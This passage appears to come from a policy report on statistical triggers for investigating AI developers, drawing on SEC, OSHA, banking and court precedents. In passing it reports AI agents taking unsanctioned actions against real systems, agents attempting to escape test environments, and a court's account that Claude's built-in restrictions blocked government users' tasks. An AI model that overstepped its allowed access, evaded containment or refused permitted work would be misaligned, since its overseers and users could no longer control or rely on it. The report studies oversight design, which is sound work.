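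The sanctions behind these estimates are much heavier than those in the AI laws described earlier. Firms in a British cartel face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and individuals face up to five years in prison. The prospect of prison gives a manager a strong personal reason to refuse to join a cartel, even if the company could easily afford the fine.

### The cost to firms that face no charges

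Investigations can harm companies that the regulator never charges. Solomon and Soltes (2021), in *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, obtained confidential records of all financial fraud investigations by the SEC, the American markets regulator, including those that ended without charges. Among companies that faced no charges, the stocks of those that disclosed the investigation underperformed the stocks of those that did not by 11.7% over the following year. Companies that disclosed were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, and their chief executives were 14% more likely to leave.

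The companies chose whether to disclose their investigations, so some of the gap may reflect worse underlying problems at the companies that disclosed them. Some uncharged companies may also have been guilty. But the more prominently a company disclosed its investigation, the worse its shares did, which suggests that publicity itself causes some of the loss.

An AI developer worth €100 billion would lose €11.7 billion if the full 11.7% applied to it. If its yearly sales were €10 billion, the 3% fine that OpenAI and Anthropic could face in Europe would be €300 million. An investigation that found nothing could therefore cost the developer 39 times as much as the fine for a proven breach.

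In the deterrence formula, publicity raises k, the harm a firm suffers from being investigated. That strengthens deterrence if the trigger is accurate. But if only 16 of 65 alerts are correct, as in the earlier example, and the regulator announces an investigation after each one, about three quarters of the harm falls on innocent firms.

The regulator can avoid most of this by keeping the early steps confidential, but insiders can then trade on knowledge that other investors lack. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2020) examined all the investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. Companies initially disclosed only 19% of them. In the undisclosed cases with the worst outcomes, insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock and made abnormal profits.

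An AI regulator could keep desk reviews and information requests confidential, and bar anyone at the developer who knows about them from trading its shares. It could publish the yearly number of alerts and their outcomes without naming the firms. But confidentiality may not last. Before the European Commission had opened a case on either OpenAI or Anthropic, the press reported that it was preparing to investigate both.

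An investigation may also lead a company to invest less. Companies typically reduced investment by 3.2% during a tax audit and by 4.1% in the next three years, according to Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests*. Some delay might be beneficial if a company is cutting corners to release a model sooner, but it harms a company that did nothing wrong, and it might slow safety research as easily as new products.

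OSHA has a simple way to limit the burden on workplaces flagged by incorrect data. An inspector who finds such an error can check the injury records and skip the full inspection (Insurance Journal, 2020). This doesn't help firms that behave well but were flagged by correct data. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, targeting by injury rate alone leads OSHA to inspect many fully compliant firms and miss dangerous ones where nobody has yet been seriously harmed.

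### Whether penalties stop people from reporting

A developer that expects each reported incident to bring an inquiry has a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose a safety test costs €100,000 and has a one in five chance of revealing an incident that triggers an inquiry costing the developer €2 million. The expected cost of the inquiry is €400,000, which raises the expected cost of running the test to €500,000.

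The effect could be large, because tests reveal incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A regulator that counted such cases would find 19 more at an organisation that ran the tests than at one that didn't.

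Aviation deals with this by separating reports from blame. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. India's AI governance guidelines similarly treat incident reports as a way to reduce harm without assigning fault. OSHA offers small and medium-sized businesses free, confidential safety advice. Its *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025) says this service is separate from enforcement and doesn't lead to penalties.

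The case for mandatory reporting with penalties is that a company can't be trusted to volunteer information that will hurt it. A pilot who reports a near collision was in danger along with the passengers, and an air traffic controller may have seen it too. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from the decision that caused an incident and may be the only one that knows about it. Immunity for reporting on time could also protect a developer that knowingly took a risk.

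OSHA's experience gives this view some support. Employers have to keep injury records, and OSHA checks a random sample of their survey answers against those records and fines them heavily for false answers. Johnson and colleagues cite past audits that found little misreporting. They also note that other government surveys often undercount injuries, partly because workers don't report some injuries to their employers. Fining employers does little to make workers report more of them.

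A regulator can combine the two approaches. It would require developers to run certain tests and report serious incidents, and would fine them heavily for hiding one. If a developer promptly reported a near miss, the regulator would carry out a desk review at most, and could not use the report as evidence for a fine unless the developer had acted recklessly. Near misses are a good place to start because developers would give up little secrecy by reporting them under this protection. Schwab and colleagues find no duty to report near misses in the 20 jurisdictions they mapped, which include the EU, and cite earlier work that found none in California either.

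### What carries over to a few very rich developers

The workplace results are averages over thousands of sites, and no AI regulator could reproduce them. If a developer has 160 serious incidents a year, a 9% reduction would prevent about 14, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about 13. An inspection could therefore make the developer safer without the regulator ever being able to prove it.

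A factory inspector also knows what to look for. A machine without a guard is a familiar hazard with a reliable remedy, and the inspector can discuss it with the manager the same day. Nobody has an equally reliable remedy for an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment. An inquiry could still find lapses such as missing logs or tests that the developer promised and never ran. Inspection should do more good with these lapses than with problems where the science is unsettled.

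Inquiry costs and fines matter less to a very large developer. One with €40 billion in yearly sales takes in about €110 million a day, so a €2 million inquiry costs it less than half an hour of sales. A fine of 3% of yearly sales would equal about 11 days of sales, and a one in ten chance of that fine has an expected cost of about one day of sales. If skipping a safety test lets the developer release a model a week before its rivals, the expected fine may not change its decision.

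In a close race, a few weeks' delay could cost a developer more than any fine for late reporting, so a delay would probably be the stronger deterrent. The EU can already restrict a model or keep it off the market. But delays also make false positives more harmful, because an innocent developer cannot recover the lost weeks. The regulator should therefore be able to check an alert while the model stays on sale, and restrict the model only when it has evidence of danger beyond the alert itself.

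## Automatic opening or a regulator's judgement

A regulator with good indicators and sensible thresholds still has to decide whether its staff must open an inquiry after every alert. Requiring this will lead them to open some inquiries that an experienced official would have skipped, but leaving the choice to them may mean they skip some they should have opened.

### What a rule gains and loses

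Officials tend to put off unpleasant decisions. Bank supervisors call it *forbearance* when they give a troubled bank more time to meet a requirement. An AI regulator that had accepted a developer's safety plan would be similarly tempted to put off finding out whether the plan had failed, since waiting another quarter would seem harmless. A binding rule removes the option to delay. It also makes favouritism harder, because officials can't ignore an alert about a company with friends in government. Developers can predict how they will be treated, and an official accused of attacking a national champion can answer that the same figure would have triggered an investigation of any company.

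Automatic opening mostly burdens the regulator's staff, who have to pursue alerts they already know to be false, for example because a company has just changed its reporting form. People who must open an inquiry they consider pointless will probably do it badly, by sending a standard letter and filing the standard reply. An automatic rule can also make the absence of an alert look like approval. After a disaster, both the regulator and the developer could say that no indicator had crossed its threshold.

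Whether automatic opening is better than a regulator's judgement depends on how much an inquiry costs compared with the value of finding a problem. In an earlier example, a regulator had 65 alerts, of which 16 were genuine. Suppose experienced staff would drop 40 of the 49 false alerts and, by mistake, 3 of the genuine ones. They would open 22 inquiries and find 13 problems. Under an automatic rule, the regulator would open 65 inquiries and find 16 problems, which is 43 more inquiries and 3 more problems. If an inquiry costs *C* and finding a problem is worth *B*, the rule is better when 3*B* > 43*C*, or when *B* is more than about 14 times *C*. If overwork or political pressure made the staff drop 10 genuine alerts instead of 3, the regulator would find 10 more problems under the rule by opening 50 more inquiries, and the rule would be better when *B* is more than 5 times *C*.

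The case for requiring the regulator to act automatically is strongest for the desk review, the step that requires the fewest resources. The less one trusts the officials, the stronger that case becomes.

### A binding rule for banks

American banking law is the main precedent, because Congress adopted a binding rule there after regulators' discretion had failed. The bank failures of the 1980s cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In *Bank Supervision* (1991), GAO reviewed a sample of 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion over which enforcement actions to take, and they preferred to work with banks informally.

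Later in 1991 Congress created *prompt corrective action*. Regulators must sort banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else has to, and take stricter steps as a bank falls. These were the ratios in 2011, unchanged since regulators first applied the law in 1992:

| Category | Total capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Core capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Core capital ÷ all assets | What follows |
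|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | under 8% | under 4% | under 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | under 6% | under 3% | under 3% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
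| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Failing one ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. Regulators keep some discretion, mostly to be stricter. After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, they can treat a bank that is run unsafely as if it were in a lower category, but they can't treat it as if it were in a higher one. A critically undercapitalised bank can stay open beyond 90 days only if its main regulator and the deposit insurer agree and document why that would be better.

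The same Act required regulators to set standards for matters other than capital, such as management and loan quality, but let them choose whether to act when a bank failed to meet them. Regulators made little use of that power.

### An accurate alarm that came too late

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. By the end of that period, another 223 were still in trouble, 46 had merged or closed voluntarily at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

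This trigger had excellent error rates. Nearly half the banks that crossed the threshold failed, and about 5% had recovered. It missed only 25 of the 295 failures. No indicator proposed for AI developers is likely to do as well.

Yet the rule did little to limit losses to the insurance fund, which was its purpose. All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the 25 banks that failed without crossing the line, the median was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the banks that came under the rule before failing, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when it first applied.

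Capital was a late indicator because a bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate before its capital does. GAO tested ratios that researchers had identified in the 1990s from earlier bank failures, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias. Bad loans were one of the clearest warning signs. The gap between banks that would fail and healthy ones was already widening in 2006, three or four years before most of the failures. A rise of one standard deviation in a bank's share of bad loans raised its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A similar rise in the concentration of its lending in a few sectors raised that chance to 3.7%. In early 2008, a model that combined such indicators estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without crossing a capital line, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

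The earlier warnings were also much less certain. Even at a 7.8% risk, about 92 of every 100 such banks would survive the year. That risk would justify asking the banks about their loans, but not closing them. A regulator could take light steps in response to early, unreliable indicators and reserve heavy steps for late, reliable ones. For an AI developer, confirmed injuries are probably a late indicator, like bank capital. Failed attempts by its agents to escape from test environments, or a growing backlog of unfinished safety tests, might come earlier.

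Regulators had plenty of warning and often did nothing, so it would be wrong to conclude that they should have relied on their own judgement. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, regulators took no enforcement action against half until the last 180 days before failure, and none against 28% until the last 90. Those shares fell to 22% and 8% for later failures, after regulators had seen the consequences of delay.

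The comparison of losses also leaves out banks that stayed above the capital threshold because they feared the consequences of falling below it. Officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason, and that the rule helped state regulators close failing banks despite pressure to wait. Another audit, by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011), found that regulators had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital had limited its effectiveness. GAO recommended considering additional triggers. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the rule, and only one wanted to abolish it without a replacement.

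### Whether a statistic is enough in law

American courts require little justification when an agency demands information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers objected when the Federal Trade Commission demanded reports on whether they were obeying an earlier order against price fixing. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency may investigate on suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. An alert that is wrong five times out of six would therefore be more than the ruling requires. The demand must still be within the agency's powers, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. The ruling doesn't itself grant the power to demand documents, so a legislature would have to give an AI regulator that power.

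Entering a company's premises is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an OSHA inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho that had come up in the agency's selection process. Nobody had complained about the business, and the owner refused to let him in. The Supreme Court held that OSHA needed a warrant if an owner refused. To get one, the agency could show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and it did not need the kind of evidence that the police need for a criminal search.

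A published threshold or a lottery fits that reasoning well because neither depends on an inspector's opinion of the company, but a threshold that officials set after seeing the figures would fit badly. With only five developers, a company could also argue that a supposedly general plan had been written with it in mind, which one plumbing firm among thousands of workplaces could hardly have argued.

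The closest European case began when the European Commission screened "hundreds of thousands" of public earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*. The Commission came to suspect that tyre makers were using these calls to signal their pricing plans to one another, and in early 2024 it raided several of them, including Michelin. Michelin asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision ordering the inspection.

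In July 2025 the court upheld most of the decision. It accepted that managers' statements on earnings calls could be "sufficiently serious indicia" of an infringement to justify an inspection, as the law firm Ashurst reports in *General Court*. But it annulled the part covering the period before 16 January 2019, so the Commission cannot use evidence it seized about those years, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). The Commission had no evidence from that time to justify the inspection, and Freshfields says that remarks in later calls about past behaviour were not enough.

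Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the same court upheld the Commission's decision in full in *Symrise*, another challenge to an unannounced inspection. The partial annulment therefore did not mean the court was turning against such inspections in general.

The software in the Michelin case only helped officials find suspicious statements, and those statements justified the raid. The court therefore did not have to decide whether an unusual number alone could have justified it. *Michelin* suggests that an AI regulator relying on a jump in a developer's incident rate in June would need something more before searching the developer's offices, and separate evidence before searching for records from two years earlier. An information request under the AI Act needs much less, since the Commission can send one whenever it needs information to check compliance.

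Competition authorities treat their own monitoring in a similar way. *Detecting Cartels for Ex Officio Investigations*, a paper for the OECD (Guimarães, 2024), advises officials to treat signs of a cartel found by monitoring an industry only as a starting point and to corroborate them with stronger evidence. Some countries let an authority open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a firm has broken the law. Requiring an investigation after every alert could conflict with that standard, because if most alerts are false, an alert alone may not amount to reasonable grounds. Most Latin American and Caribbean countries have no clear standard and leave the decision to the authority.

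### When officials choose the target

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows why companies might also want a rule. The dispute was about government purchasing, not a safety inquiry, but the central question was whether officials had used their wide discretion to assess a risk or to punish a critic.

The Pentagon, officially the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. The Pentagon then issued designations under two different laws, so two courts reviewed them.

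In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the court said the company could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding if asked. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a different law, which would have treated the company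 as essential to national security.

In September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views. It also found that prompt notice with a chance to contest the decision afterwards was fair.

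The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

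The courts applied different laws, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other. But both courts had to use emails, speeches and a short memorandum to work out why officials had acted. With a rule set in advance, a court could instead check whether the figure had crossed the threshold and whether other companies with the same figure had been treated the same way.

However, a statistical trigger would not have prevented the dispute. A rule that requires a regulator to act on an alert stops it from sparing a company it favors, but the regulator can still pursue a company it dislikes without any alert. To prevent that, the rule would also have to restrict action without an alert, and a strict version would stop officials from following up a credible tip from an employee. A milder version would let them act without an alert if they wrote down their reasons first and heard the company's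 answer before taking any public step. That would have addressed the procedural fault that the California court found, but officials determined to punish a company could still come up with reasons.

### A graduated design

A regulator can set strict rules for the steps that take few resources and keep more discretion over those that take many. The following design is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

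The regulator watches five developers and checks five indicators for each every month:

- serious incidents per million users;
- harmful conversations in a random sample;
- user complaints;
- attempts by agents in tests to reach systems that are off limits;
- missed filings and evaluations.

That makes 300 checks a year. Suppose six of them coincide with a real problem and the thresholds catch three. Suppose also that the false positive rate is 5% rather than the stated 1%, since the American vaccine researchers got nine false alerts when they should have expected one or two. The other 294 checks then produce about 15 false alerts. Along with the three correct ones, that makes about 18 alerts a year.

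Each alert leads to a desk review, which staff must finish within ten working days, about as long as the EU allows for a qualified alert. Staff resolve 10 of the false alerts and send information requests for the other eight. Four specified events a year, such as a theft of model weights, lead directly to information requests, bringing the total to 12. In three of these cases, officials find evidence of a breach and open a formal investigation. The regulator also audits four quarterly reports at random.

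| Step | How binding | Cases a year | Staff-days per case | Staff-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Automatic | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Confidential information request | Presumptive after a desk review, automatic after an event | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Random audit | Automatic | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Formal investigation | Only on evidence beyond the alert | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |

The total is 1,930 staff-days, or about nine full-time people if each works 220 days a year. That is a quarter of the AI Office's 36-person unit. The least certain figure is the 400 staff-days for a formal investigation, which is about three times what METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic. If each investigation took 800 staff-days, the regulator would need about 14 people.

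If every alert instead led automatically to a formal investigation, the 18 alerts alone would take 7,200 staff-days, or the work of 33 people. Fifteen of the 18 investigations would stem from false alerts.

### Objections to each step

A government could protect a developer by having the developer's threshold raised before any alert occurs. The regulator could reduce this risk by fixing all thresholds before the year begins, using the same formula for every developer, and letting changes take effect only in the following year. Officials could still choose a lenient formula, but they couldn't adjust it to protect one company after seeing that year's figures.

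Desk reviews may become a formality. If 15 of 18 alerts are false, an analyst who closes all 18 will be right 83% of the time, and a ten-day deadline encourages analysts to do so. Closing an alert should require the analyst to name the innocent cause and the data that support it, and a colleague who doesn't know the first verdict should repeat a few of the reviews each year. Without such requirements, England's hospital regulator in most cases kept no record of why it had pursued or dropped an alert.

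Publishing the reasons for closures is meant to open the regulator to criticism, but it can also reveal which developer was involved. With only five companies, readers could easily guess which one had a sudden rise in complaints in March. The regulator could publish all the year's closures together, several months later, and leave out details that identify a company. Some readers would still guess correctly, but a case closed months earlier would attract less attention.

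The confidential information request could repeat the banking problem of the 1980s, when regulators worked quietly with banks and believed they were making progress. A developer could send thousands of pages, offer a series of meetings and keep a request open for a year without resolving anything. So this step needs its own deadline. If officials have neither closed the case nor opened a formal investigation after 90 days, they should have to explain the delay in writing to a body outside the regulator, such as a parliamentary committee that can hear evidence in private. Officials with a good reason should be able to take longer, because the deadline only requires an explanation. That should answer developers who object that 90 days is too short for a difficult technical question.

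Requiring further evidence before a formal investigation protects innocent developers, but it also gives officials discretion again at the step where political pressure is greatest. An official who doesn't want to find evidence can usually avoid finding it. Congress addressed a similar problem by limiting the reasons for keeping a failing bank open. An AI regulator could list the findings that normally require a formal investigation, such as a false incident figure, a promised test that never took place or a refusal to answer. If officials confirmed one of these and still declined to open a case, they would have to publish their reasons and name the company. These findings concern conduct, so a developer would not face a public investigation merely because it had an unlucky quarter.

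Event triggers cover grave incidents that a rate would miss, but a developer may deny that an event meets the definition. For instance, OpenAI or Anthropic could dispute whether a break-in during a test was a "loss of control". If the trigger applies to any credible report of an event, including one in the press, the regulator can ask its questions first and settle the definition later. However, some requests will then concern rumours, possibly including some started by a rival.

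Random audits are the easiest step to cut because they find nothing when the industry is honest. They are also the design's only regular check on a developer whose figures look normal. Four audits a year can't show that all five developers are safe, and the regulator should say so whenever it reports a year without alerts. If the audits keep finding serious problems that raised no alert, the regulator is using the wrong indicators, as the bank regulators were, and changing the threshold won't fix that.
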